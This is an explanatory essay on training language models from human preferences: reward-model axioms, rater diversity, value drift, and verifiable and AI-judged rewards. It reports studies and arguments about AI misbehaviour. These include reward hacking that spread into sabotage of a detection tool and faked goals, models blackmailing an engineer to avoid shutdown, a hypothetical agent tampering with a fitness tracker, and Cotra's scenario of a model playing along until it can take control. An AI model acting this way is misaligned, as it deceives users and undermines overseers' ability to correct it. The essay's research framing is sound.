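The example with three answers already breaks the second condition, since majorities support the order A, B, C but the scores give B, A, C. The Borda count does meet the first condition. But a real reward model can't set each answer's score separately, because it calculates all scores from the same parameters. Ge and colleagues study the simplest such model, which adds up an answer's features, each multiplied by a fixed weight.

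In an example adapted from their proof, answers have two features, detail and warmth. For 60% of raters, an answer's value is its detail plus its warmth. The other 40% dislike detail and don't care about warmth.

| Answer | Detail | Warmth | Value to the 60% | Value to the 40% | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 3 | −2 | 0.54 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 0.27 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
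| D | −0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.03 |

If raters compare A, B and C, the best fit gives detail a weight of about 0.27 and warmth 0. The model then scores D, which is slightly warmer and slightly less detailed than C. Everyone prefers D to C, but D gets the lower score. Ge and colleagues prove that this can happen even when the data include the comparison on which everyone agrees. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, found a wrong value in the proof, but the result still holds when it is corrected.

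A more flexible reward model doesn't remove the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, prove that more complicated formulas and small neural networks can still violate unanimous preferences when the model's size is fixed in advance. They also find that the simple weighted sum respects unanimity if the differences between compared answers are equally large and spread evenly across all directions, although its scores can still go against a consistent majority.

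Ge and colleagues propose a rule that meets both conditions. It fills the ranking from the top. Each place goes to the answer that beats the most others by majority vote, chosen from those that a weighted sum could put there without overruling a unanimous preference. The rule requires the majority preference for every pair of answers, which developers would have to estimate. Nasipuri and colleagues instead keep the usual kind of data and train the weights to violate fewer unanimous and majority preferences. On one set of real human judgements, their method produced 16% fewer violations than ordinary fitting.

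These proofs show that such failures can happen, but not how often they do in large reward models, whose features also change during training. Thousands of raters will also rarely all agree on which answer is better. Hollender and Kraiczy think the result matters more when the "voters" are a few written principles. In that case, an answer that is less helpful and more toxic than another could get the higher score.

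### Who are the raters?

All of these results are for a fixed group of raters. InstructGPT relied on about 40 contractors, and two public datasets have since included many more people. PRISM, which Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues released in 2024, links people's backgrounds and stated values to their ratings of 21 chatbots in about 8,000 live conversations. Its 1,500 participants were born in 75 countries, though they lived in far fewer. They included samples matched to the British and American censuses. Kirk and colleagues found that the ranking of chatbots depended partly on who took part. But all the participants were English-speaking online workers, so the group leaves out most of the world's people.

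Lily Hong Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that the respondents' preferences varied much more than the answers of 21 leading language models. They therefore created Community Alignment in 2025, a dataset in which people from the same five countries made almost 200,000 comparisons of answers written to reflect different values.

PRISM's participants also described in their own words how an AI model should behave. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) sorted these 1,500 descriptions by the values they mentioned. Truthfulness was the most common, appearing in 49% of them, and no other value appeared in even a quarter. Even those who asked for truthfulness meant different things by it. Some wanted sources, some expert opinion, and some unpopular views. People disagreed outright about whether a chatbot should seem human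 and how strict its safety limits should be. Many also distinguished between what it should do by default and what it should do on request, which a choice between two answers can't record.

The descriptions averaged 40 words, so they show what came to mind first. Someone who didn't mention truthfulness may still want it. Two people who sorted the same sample agreed only moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.49. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also suggest that chatbots still make up facts because training fails to identify what users want. This explanation seems doubtful, since a developer can know that users want accuracy without knowing how to produce it.

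### Representative panels

The simplest response is to recruit raters who resemble the people a model will affect. This would correct a sample that is mostly rich, young or American. It would not have preserved the information about Pell Grants, because a perfectly representative panel of that chatbot's users would also have voted against it by 80% to 20%. Developers still need a way of combining votes so that the same minority doesn't lose every time.

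Large panels are also expensive, so some researchers use AI to predict how each person would choose and ask people only about selected comparisons. The AI predicts some people's choices better than others'. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) proposes collecting real answers where they should correct the largest errors, with extra weight for people whom the AI predicts badly and for any group the developer chooses to favour. With real answers for 20% of comparisons, the method recovered 75 to 86% of the accuracy lost by relying on AI predictions alone. That test used simulated characters with artificial preferences, so it remains to be seen whether the method works as well for real people.

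### Keeping the spread of opinion

Developers could also give each answer a range of possible scores instead of a single number. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models to do this, with wide ranges where the raters' choices conflict. They tested the models on HH-RLHF, a dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, but did not give the models this information. The models still detected the conflict. In one version, the answers themselves explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined.

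They then used prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 25% of these prompts. A model that kept a range of possible scores for each answer, and judged the answer by a score near the bottom of that range, preferred the harmful answer for 13%. It was almost as good at recognising helpful answers to ordinary requests, with 66% accuracy compared with the ordinary model's 68%.

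Judging an answer by the low end of its range of ratings gives something close to a veto to the raters who like it least. That makes sense when they object that the answer would help someone commit a crime, but much less sense when a minority dislikes an accurate answer about evolution. The spread of ratings shows that people disagree, but not who is right or whose objection should count, so someone still has to choose how cautious to be.

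### Different answers for different people

If the chatbot knew which students came from poor families, it could tell them about the Pell Grant without mentioning it to everyone else. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extend Nash learning to train one model that adapts to the groups a user belongs to. Their method achieves the best possible worst-case distortion for every group at once. If nearly everyone in a group has the same favourite answer, the group's distortion approaches 1, which means almost nothing is lost.

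Groups overlap. Someone may be young, religious and a nurse, and ten such yes-or-no traits give 1,024 combinations, most with too few raters to learn from. Brodkey and colleagues avoid training on each combination separately, so the amount of data they need grows only slowly with the number of groups, though small groups still require more. They tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person. The worst-off group's average distortion was 1.08, compared with 1.28 under ordinary Nash learning.

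Different preferences about coffee are easy to accommodate because each person's choice affects only that person. When a user wants help harassing a neighbour, the user's preferences alone can't decide whether the model should help. Personalisation may also harm the user, for example if he believes in an imaginary plot and prefers a chatbot that agrees with him. Kirk and colleagues have therefore proposed "personalisation within bounds", in which users can adapt a model as long as it follows the community's rules. This avoids many needless conflicts over tone and taste, but it can't settle the hardest disagreements, which are about where the bounds should be.

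### Public input to written rules

Developers could ask the public to help write those rules. Participants could then discuss reasons and exceptions, such as what a model should do only on request, which they can't do by choosing between two answers. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found only one attempt to involve the public in writing a constitution for an AI model, and it was limited to Americans. OpenAI's consultation on its Model Spec reached more countries, but participants could only influence the document and had no authority over it.

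The most serious difficulty is that people can agree on a rule but disagree about what it requires. Almost everyone might vote for "be truthful", whether they want expert opinion or unpopular views. The disagreement returns when someone has to judge whether a particular answer about vaccines follows the rule. If developers train one reward model on judgements made under several such rules, they also have to combine the rules into a single score, which raises the same problems as combining different people's preferences.

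## What does a model trained on human preferences come to value?

Training on a reward model's scores makes a language model give some answers more often to requests like those in training, no matter whose ratings or rules the reward model is based on. The scores don't determine how the language model will respond to a request unlike any of those, which depends on what it has come to value.

A model's values can mean its stable patterns of choice. A model values honesty in this sense if it favours honest answers across many subjects and wordings, even when a user pushes it the other way. This definition leaves open whether the model has experiences or cares how things turn out. A few good answers do little to prove that such a pattern exists. In *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), models trained on documents about Claude's character answered differently depending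 on whether they were asked what Claude thinks or what "you" think.

### Ratings, scores and behaviour

Raters' preferences, the reward model's scores and the trained model's goals can all differ. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) measured the gap between the first two, using a small open reward model and the 160,800 comparisons in HH-RLHF. Training on these comparisons raised the reward model's agreement with the raters from 57% to 74%, so it still scored the rejected answer higher in about a quarter of cases. In 8% of cases, it agreed with the raters before training but not after.

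Some of the remaining disagreements between the reward model and the raters may be the raters' mistakes. GPT-4 Turbo labelled the same pairs separately. It agreed with the raters on 86% of the pairs where the reward model had agreed with them both before and after training, but on only 34% of the pairs where the reward model had disagreed with them both times.

The second gap opens on requests unlike those in training, which the trained model answers without any reward model to guide it.

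### An error nobody will notice

Suppose two AI models are trained to keep a charity's accounts, and raters check every entry and penalise every mistake. One model learns to aim for accurate accounts, and the other for accounts that raters approve of. Both write the same entries and receive the same scores, so nothing in the ratings favours one over the other.

A year later, the assistant finds an old error of its own that overstated the charity's income by £40,000. Nobody else is likely to notice, and a correction would embarrass the treasurer just before she meets the trustees. The model that aims for accuracy reports the error, while the one that aims for approval has a reason to keep quiet.

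Developers could add cases like this to training, but somebody has to rate them. A rater who knows about the error will prefer the answer that mentions it, so the honest answer is again the one that wins approval. A rater who doesn't know may prefer the answer that omits it. In either case, a model that successfully seeks approval would give the answer the rater prefers. Ratings can therefore penalize honesty, but they penalize approval-seeking only when the model misjudges what the rater knows or wants.

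Tests outside training help, but developers can't safely test a model in situations where it could successfully go rogue. Carlsmith (2025), in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, calls these situations "dangerous inputs" and argues that an AI's motivations must hold up there as well. Good behaviour so far doesn't show whether they would. evhub (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, first written for colleagues at Anthropic, judges most current language models "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about future ones.

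### Does reward become the goal?

Ajeya Cotra argued in 2022 that training on approval favours models that pursue approval. Her essay *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* describes a hypothetical company that trains a model called Alex on human feedback across a wide range of tasks. Its raters, like all raters, have biases and false beliefs. Whenever they reward a pleasing falsehood over an unwelcome truth, a model that predicts their reaction does better than one that is always honest. Punishing Alex when raters catch it lying teaches it to avoid detectable lies.

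Cotra calls this playing the training game. She expects a model that plays it well to look safe for as long as people can correct it, and perhaps to take control once they can't. A model with some goal other than reward could also behave well in training to pursue that goal later, so her argument doesn't depend on Alex wanting reward for its own sake. She assumes that developers take no specific steps to prevent this outcome.

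Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target*, published the same year, disputes that a trained model will pursue reward by default. In common reinforcement learning methods, reward is a number used to update the model, strengthening whatever computation led to the rewarded action. Turner imagines a person who presses a button to reward a robot for putting rubbish in a bin. The robot's network is processing rubbish and bins when the person presses the button, so the reward strengthens habits such as picking up rubbish when it comes into view. If the robot later discovers the button, its training will not have strengthened any tendency to press it. Turner accepts that a model could come to pursue reward, but thinks this would need its own explanation.

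The main question is whether the answers that training strengthens already involve thoughts about the rater. As with sycophancy, training can amplify only a tendency the model already has. If 1% of a model's answers begin with a guess about what the rater wants, and these answers score 0.5 higher than the rest, training at strength 10 raises their share to about 60%, but a share that starts at zero stays there however strong the training.

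Assuming no initial tendency to seek reward is reasonable for a robot that has only processed images of rubbish, but much less so for a language model, which has probably read about raters, reward models and how to please an examiner. Turner is still right that reward doesn't by itself give a model a goal, but Cotra's account requires only a small initial tendency and raters who make predictable mistakes.

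### Cheating that spread

In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published an experiment on this question, *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*. Reward hacking means earning a high reward without doing what the designers intended. The researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training, choosing ones where the cheats worked.

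The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. Around the same time, it began to misbehave in ways the training had never rewarded, such as cooperating with malicious users and pretending to have better goals than it had. When the researchers had it work on code for a tool to detect reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. Further training with human feedback on ordinary chat requests made it behave well in chat, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent.

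Part of this fits Cotra's account. The model found and exploited the gap between the reward and what its designers wanted, and ordinary safety training then taught it to behave well only in some settings. But pursuit of reward doesn't obviously explain why the model would help a malicious user. It seems to have learned something broader, more like the character of an AI that cheats.

Another result of the experiment supports Turner. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still learned to cheat but didn't develop most of the other misbehaviour. The reward was the same with or without that instruction, so the reward alone can't have determined what the model came to pursue. The experiment is less direct evidence about the effect of raters' approval, because the rewards came from automatic tests and the researchers had deliberately taught the model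 how to cheat.

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, explain why such an instruction might work. If the prompt includes an instruction to show a trait, training can link the trait to that instruction and is less likely to link it to good answers in general. They tested this idea, known as inoculation prompting, on preference data. They altered the training examples for 5% of prompts to favour a trait such as overconfidence or cheerfulness, which made a Llama model with 8 billion parameters show the trait more often. This effect was substantially smaller when they included an instruction to show the trait during training and then removed it.

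### What the reward model starts with

A reward model starts out as a language model, with whatever leanings it picked up in pretraining, its initial training on a huge body of text. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested whether any of these leanings remain in the reward model in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. They had ten leading reward models, built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma, score every possible one-word answer to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

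Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", higher than Gemma-based models did, and words about relationships, such as "friends", lower. The difference was about 0.4 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect. An earlier study by some of the same researchers compared two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preference data. The Llama-based one scored "Freedom" highest and the Gemma-based one "Love".

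Gemma-based and Llama-based models differ in degree. On average, the ten top-scoring words for Gemma-based models included 5 about relationships and none about individual achievement, compared with 3.7 and 2.3 for Llama-based models. The original language models showed the same difference in the probabilities they gave these words, even before any training on example answers or preferences.

Christian and colleagues tested whether preference data would remove this gap by training their own reward models, built from small versions of Llama and Gemma, with identical data and settings. With 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed early in training and then stopped narrowing. With about 100,000 or more, most of it disappeared. But reward models built from Qwen, a Chinese model family, still differed from both of the others after 100,000 comparisons. Another team's Llama-based and Gemma-based models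 differed strikingly from each other after more than 630,000, perhaps because that team's method is designed to preserve some of the original model's abilities.

Two developers who buy identical ratings can end up with different reward models because they started from different language models. One-word answers are very different from a real conversation, though, and a preference for "Freedom" may have little effect on advice about a mole.

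### Which stage changes a model's opinions?

A model's opinions can also change after pretraining, either in supervised fine-tuning, when it learns to imitate example answers, or in the preference training that usually follows. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters through both stages. They repeatedly gave each model 550 questions on 11 contested topics, such as whether to stop immigration, and had GPT-4o classify its answers as supportive, neutral or opposed.

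Supervised fine-tuning changed the answers quickly. When the smallest Llama model learned from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with an older ChatGPT model, the neutral share of its answers on immigration rose by 38 percentage points and was close to its peak after only 9% of the training. When the same model learned from Alpaca, a set of machine-written examples, the neutral share hardly moved and the supportive share rose by 15 points. These shifts matched the training examples, since 72% of the relevant ones in WildChat were neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive. The datasets' creators had wanted to teach models to follow instructions, not to hold opinions on immigration.

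Bhatia and colleagues understate some of their own results when they describe the changes during preference training as minimal. With one popular dataset, the share of supportive answers on climate change rose by 20 percentage points under PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm used for InstructGPT, and by 27 points under SimPO, a simpler relative of direct preference optimisation. Most of the other shifts they report for this dataset were smaller. The usual explanation for small shifts is that the preferred and rejected answers in such datasets differ mainly in style and seldom take opposite sides.

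To test this explanation, they created 9,453 pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. When the supportive answer was always marked as preferred, direct preference optimisation raised the share of supportive answers on immigration by 53 points and SimPO raised it by 15, while PPO left it unchanged. PPO changed it more when the penalty for moving away from the starting model was weaker. Preference training can therefore reshape a model's opinions, but how much depends on what the pairs contrast and how strongly the developer penalises moving away from the starting model.

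Results from larger models give some support to the idea that earlier training stages matter most. Google DeepMind's interpretability team compared the released versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions that had been through only pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. The released and earlier versions scored remarkably alike on tests of misalignment, harmful answers and reward hacking. The team doesn't extend this finding to other companies' models. But Bhalla and colleagues found that training an open model on Dolci, a common preference dataset, made it easier to trick into harmful answers than it had been after supervised fine-tuning.

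In a later post, Google DeepMind's team reports that when supervised fine-tuning causes a problem, deleting the bad examples often works surprisingly poorly as a fix. One such problem was a tendency to blackmail people in contrived scenarios.

### Leaning further than the data

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, controlled the exact mix of opinions in the training data. They took American survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different majority answers. They built training sets in which one group's answers made up from 0 to 100% of the total, in ten-point steps, and trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. All five of their training sequences began with supervised fine-tuning, and four continued with direct preference optimisation, reinforcement learning or both. The split between the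 groups' answers varied only in the last stage, and any earlier stage used an even split.

On reworded versions of questions from training, the models' answers usually matched the larger group's preference more often than the data did. The table shows the difference for three models and three pairs of groups. If a model's answers had always matched the larger group's preference, the difference would have averaged 25 points.

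| Training sequence | Average excess (percentage points) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 15.4 | 13.2 to 17.3 |
| Then direct preference optimisation | 16.5 | 13.6 to 18.0 |
| Then reinforcement learning | 8.9 | 1.1 to 15.2 |
| Then direct preference optimisation, then reinforcement learning | 4.4 | 0.2 to 8.4 |
| Then reinforcement learning, then direct preference optimisation | 12.9 | −5.7 to 17.6 |

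Part of the excess comes from the scoring, which counts only a model's most probable answer. A model that gave the larger group's answer a 70% probability on every question, matching the data, would count as siding with that group every time. When Liu and colleagues used the full probabilities, the excess shrank but didn't disappear. It largely went away when the models reasoned before answering. On questions that training hadn't covered, the models moved in the same direction as the data, but generally less far.

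They also tried to remove a partisan leaning from models that already had one. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on a roughly even mix of opinions removed it whatever the model's starting point. Direct preference optimisation on an even mix barely changed the models' leanings, and a strongly partisan model needed data in which the other side had a clear majority to lose its leaning.

Models with equal scores could have different training histories. Some of the Llama models that ended up siding with Democrats had been neutral after the first stage, and others had sided with Democrats from the start. In two-stage sequences, an instruction to ignore earlier instructions and give the Republican answer changed 39% of the relevant answers from the models that had been neutral, but only 14% from those that had sided with Democrats from the start. The same instruction changed only 2% of answers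 from models that had switched from the Republican side, yet 59% of those models' answers changed back when the researchers partly undid the parameter changes from the last stage. If a value is a stable pattern of choice, measuring how often a model agrees with each side is not enough to identify it.

### From ketchup to pesto

A model's choices can also shift on subjects that its preference data barely mention. In *How Language Models Learn Taste*, Parikh (2026) asked 102 models about 42 kinds of product. The most common answer was Nike when he asked for the name of a running shoe brand, but Brooks when he asked the models to recommend one and then pick. The most common pick differed from the most common name in 26 of the 42 categories, including browsers, where it was Firefox instead of Chrome, and airlines, where it was Singapore Airlines instead of Delta.

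To trace the source of this taste, Parikh examined three open models whose developers had released a copy after each training stage: OLMo 3 7B, OLMo 3.1 32B and Tulu 3 8B. He showed every copy the same short lists of brands and measured the probability of each pick. Pretraining had already linked the recommended brands with the language of advice, and supervised fine-tuning left the picks mostly unchanged. Direct preference optimisation then raised the commonly picked brand's share over the commonly named one by 24, 16 and 11 points respectively. Later reinforcement learning left these probabilities about the same, although the answers Parikh sampled from OLMo 3 7B changed mainly at this stage.

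OLMo 3 can't have learned these picks directly from its preference data. Parikh searched 260,000 of the pairs used to train it for requests for advice in the 26 categories, and found three preferred answers and one rejected answer that named the picked brand first. The change also went beyond brands. When OLMo 3 7B had to choose a sauce, the probability of pesto was 5% after pretraining, 27% after supervised fine-tuning and 67% after direct preference optimisation, while ketchup fell from 72% to 6%.

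Parikh suspects that the taste comes from the AI models that judged which answers were better. GPT-4o rated the answers in Tulu 3's data, and preference training moved Tulu's picks about 8 points towards the brands that GPT-4o recommends. He tested a newer version of GPT-4o than the one that did the rating, so the match is approximate. Preference training also tended to favour brands that were less obvious to the original model, though this correlation was weak. The judges may have preferred answers that seemed thoughtful over ones that seemed obvious, and the models may have applied this preference when recommending products such as shoes and sauces.

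Liu and colleagues found a related effect without training the second model on preferences. They had models with political, religious or educational leanings answer 5,000 questions from ordinary tests, including school mathematics problems, and trained smaller models on the answers. The smaller models picked up the leanings. A developer could therefore check training data for unwanted opinions, find none, and still end up with a model that has them.

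Parikh's brand study and Bhatia and colleagues measured different things, which may explain why they appear to conflict on which stage matters most. A preference for the more considered answer could change which shoe a model recommends without changing its position on immigration. AI judges also supplied the preferences for all three of Parikh's open models, and human raters might have produced a different taste. His study is therefore better evidence that preferences spread to new subjects than of what tastes human preferences would produce.

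### Do reasons generalise better?

If rewarding an answer teaches a model more or less than developers intend, they could also try to teach it the reasons for the answer. Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic tested this on Claude Sonnet 4. Their main tests put the model in fictional dilemmas where it could act on its own and might blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotage a rival's research, or frame someone for a crime.

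Training the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations reduced its average rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Selecting examples with the preference model that Anthropic used for RLHF worked even worse, probably because that model was poor at identifying good behaviour in such situations. When the examples also included the AI's ethical reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3%, and nearly three times as much data reduced it to about 1%.

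Another set of examples worked as well with about one twenty-eighth as much data. In these, a user faced the dilemma and Claude gave advice, so none of the examples showed an AI resisting temptation. As a last step, Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles more closely. Without that step, the rate was 19%. The model trained on advice also did best on a broader test of misbehaviour, whereas training on the dilemmas themselves mostly improved results on similar dilemmas.

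This experiment is good evidence that examples of correct behaviour aren't enough, but it doesn't isolate the effect of reasons. Rewriting an answer can also make it clearer, more careful or more consistent in tone, and any of these changes might help. The reasons are explanations in the answer, so the experiment doesn't show that the model acts because of them.

Kutasov and colleagues think the original misbehaviour came from a gap in training. Most of the human feedback and other safety training for Claude 4 had used ordinary chats, in which the model couldn't take actions. In an unfamiliar setting, the model seemed to fall back on what pretraining had taught it about AIs, including those in science fiction. It behaved worse when the AI in the scenario wasn't named Claude. In one experiment, training on documents about Claude's principles and stories about admirable AIs reduced the blackmail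 rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. In another, the benefits of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

They don't claim that any of this would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating, or that they have covered every situation that matters. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which trained on dilemmas like those in the tests, almost never resorted to blackmail in those tests. But in very different situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the newer training.

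Seven months later, another Anthropic researcher was less hopeful. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Both accounts can be true, because teaching reasons can work better than teaching behaviour and still fail in many cases. Lindsey is giving a general judgement, not reporting a single experiment, but Lindsey's team investigates such failures in current models.

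Lindsey also reports that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Two models could then give identical explanations for reporting an accounting error, even if one reported it because the accounts should be right and the other because somebody might check. His team is therefore developing ways to directly examine the activity inside a model.

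## Can training do without human feedback?

Examining a model's internal activity may help developers find out what it values, but it doesn't give them a better signal to train on. Raters make mistakes and reward flattery, so some researchers want training to depend on them less. David Silver and Richard Sutton, leading researchers in reinforcement learning, go further than most. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they write that they expect AI systems to learn mainly from the consequences of their own actions.

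### Judging a cake before or after eating it

Silver and Sutton object that raters in RLHF usually judge an action before anyone has seen its effects, which they call prejudgement. For example, an expert might read two cake recipes and pick one. A grounded reward instead comes from the measured consequences of an action. It can still come from a person, such as someone who eats the cake and reports whether it was tasty. It can also be an exam result, a resting heart rate or the strength of a new material in a simulator.

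In "Welcome to the Era of Experience", David Silver and Richard Sutton argue that training an agent on people's ratings of its actions, made before anyone sees the results, usually limits its performance, because the agent can't discover a strategy that its raters fail to appreciate. Their example of learning without that limit is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that began with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and then generated a hundred million more by working with a program that checks proofs.

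Human feedback often limits a model less than this argument suggests, because the limit is what raters can recognise, which may be well beyond what they can do. Christiano and colleagues' raters could recognise a good backflip by a simulated robot, although they could not have demonstrated one.

Grounded rewards would still correct some serious errors, such as the reassuring answer about the mole if a biopsy later found cancer. But consequences can take years to appear. Silver and Sutton note that even a drug designed with AI needs real-world trials, and they think such delays may slow AI's self-improvement. For a poem about a goldfish, the only consequence that matters is how readers respond, so the grounded reward would again be a reader's opinion.

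### Who decides what to measure?

A single measurement would be a poor goal for a general-purpose assistant, so Silver and Sutton suggest letting users guide the choice of reward. A user might say "improve my fitness", and a neural network would combine her heart rate, sleep and daily steps into a reward. The agent would learn whatever behaviour scored highest on that reward. The user would then report how satisfied she was, and the network would adjust the combination until the agent's behaviour satisfied her.

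Suppose, with invented numbers, that the reward is the gain in steps plus w times the gain in sleep. A daily walk adds 3 units of steps and 1 of sleep. An exhausting exercise programme adds 8 units of steps but reduces sleep by 2. If w is 1, the walk scores 4 and the programme 6, so the agent learns to recommend the programme. The user complains, and the network raises w to 2. The walk now scores 5 and the programme 4, so the agent switches to the walk. The scheme is attractive because one complaint can redirect a great deal of automatic learning.

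Human judgement still plays a large part in this. Somebody decided which measurements the network could use, the user chose the goal, and her satisfaction determines the weights. Her satisfaction can mislead, as other ratings do. Participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues gave higher ratings to replies that told them they were in the right.

### Does the agent care about the user?

Suppose the agent can also tamper with the user's fitness watch. Tampering adds 9 units of recorded steps and 3 of recorded sleep, and it scores higher than the walk or the exercise programme for every positive value of w. The user is delighted with her figures and reports that she is satisfied, so her feedback does not lead the network to change the reward.

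Some alignment researchers think better measurements would fall far short of solving the problem. Adjusting the weights only picks one reward from a range of possible ones. If a very capable agent could earn all of them by deceiving or coercing people, choosing between them better wouldn't help. A penalty for signs of distress, for example, would give the agent a reason to suppress the signs. It might understand the user's wishes perfectly, as a con artist understands a victim's, and still disregard them. Most people care about what others want, partly because of social instincts, but nobody knows how to write those instincts as a reward.

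Silver and Sutton expect people to correct bad rewards by trial and error. If an agent were making too many paperclips, the system could change its reward in response to human concern before the agent used up the Earth's resources. They compare this to how people revise the goals they set each other when someone games those goals, and accept that it doesn't guarantee perfect alignment. Engineers already fix many faults this way. It works as long as somebody notices the fault and can still change the system, but an agent that is good at planning around obstacles might hide the fault until nobody could correct it.

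A better reply is that reward alone doesn't determine what a system comes to value. In Anthropic's experiment on cheating, the same rewards led to much less misbehaviour when the researchers told the model that cheating was acceptable. An agent that started as a language model would also have learned from human writing how considerate people behave, and might keep much of this while learning from measurements, so we shouldn't assume that every agent with a measured reward would be ruthless. But such an agent's concern for people would come from human data, and Silver and Sutton expect agents to learn from far more data from their own experience. Their proposal gives users a way to direct a capable agent, but no separate reason to expect the agent to care about them.

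### Answers that a computer can check

The most successful substitute for raters so far, the verifiable reward, is narrower than Silver and Sutton's proposal. It comes from an automatic check of correctness, such as comparison with a known answer, software tests or a proof checker. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, credit such rewards with substantial improvements in mathematics, logic puzzles and programming.

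Suppose a model attempts a programming problem eight times, and two of its programs pass every test. Each attempt scores 1 for passing or 0 for failing, and nobody has to read the programs to score them. The average score is 0.25, and a common training method called GRPO compares each attempt with that average. The successes are 0.75 above it and the failures 0.25 below, and training makes the model more likely to write programs like the successes. If all eight attempts fail, their scores are the same and the model learns nothing from comparing them, so developers need problems that the model can solve some of the time.

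People contribute earlier, by choosing the problems and writing the tests, and a mistake at that stage can do more damage than a rater's. If a test is missing, every program that exploits the gap is rewarded, whereas a rater who misjudges a program spoils only one comparison. When Wen and colleagues rewarded a model based on only the two simplest tests, evaluators approved more of its programs, although the programs were hardly more correct.

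Proof checkers are much harder to fool, but they show only that a formal statement follows from the rules. Mathematicians still have to confirm that the statement means what they intended and decide whether it was worth proving.

Many valuable tasks have no such check. Ye and Benton's examples are alignment research, diplomacy and moral philosophy. Ordinary conversation often lacks one too. A program can confirm that a reply includes a doctor's telephone number, but not that it is tactful.

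### AI judges and written principles

For tasks without an automatic check, developers can have a model judge the answers. The best-known procedure is Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022. Developers first write a list of principles. A model drafts answers, criticises them using a principle and rewrites them, and developers train the model on the revisions. A model then compares pairs of answers and picks the one that better fits a principle. Developers use these choices as preference data to train a reward model, then apply reinforcement learning as in ordinary RLHF. In the original version, AI feedback replaced raters only for harmlessness, and people still judged helpfulness.

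Anthropic's constitution for Claude and OpenAI's Model Spec, which the company revised in October 2026, are current examples of written principles. Companies have used such principles to produce training examples and to judge answers. In experiments by Kutasov and colleagues, Claude rewrote answers to fit Anthropic's principles more closely. When OpenAI consulted the public, a reasoning model ranked answers according to the Model Spec. Written principles have a clear advantage over ratings because anyone can read a published rule and object to it, while few people could work out a rule implied by thousands of rankings.

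Someone or something still has to apply the principles. If a dying patient asks how long she has left, honesty and kindness may require different answers, and a judge given a document that lists both has to balance them. How an AI judge does so depends on its own training, which may well have included human ratings. The judge can also pass on preferences that no principle mentions to the model being trained, as GPT-4o may have done with its preferences for certain brands.

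A model may also learn to aim for its AI judge's approval. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, which might not be what the user wants. This is one commentator's impression, not a measurement. Training on human raters' approval can produce the same fault.

### Criteria for a single request

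General principles leave a lot to the judge, so some developers use a rubric, which is a written list of criteria for grading an answer. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, give the basic calculation. A judge scores the answer on each criterion, and the reward is the weighted sum:

reward = w₁ × s₁ + w₂ × s₂ + … + wₖ × sₖ

Here s is the score on a criterion and w is its weight. Suppose a rubric for the question about the mole gives 6 points for advising an examination this week, 3 for describing the warning signs accurately, and 1 for a calm tone. A calm, reassuring answer that describes the signs but doesn't advise an examination scores 4. A blunt answer that only tells the man to see a doctor this week scores 6. If the weights were 3, 3 and 4, the reassuring answer would win 7 to 3. Even if a judge marks every criterion correctly,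 the winner depends on the weights, which somebody has to choose.

A rubric can list honesty and brevity as separate criteria, while a rater's click records only an overall preference. If a model trained with the rubric gives bad advice, its developers can check which criterion rewarded it.

Shan and Shao compare a constitution to a prior distribution over criteria, which represents what is likely to matter before anyone has seen the request. A rubric is what remains after taking the request into account. They offer this as a common vocabulary and don't suggest that every system calculates such probabilities. In these terms, a model that exploits a rubric has overfitted to a single guess about what matters, so it meets the criteria as written but misses their purpose.

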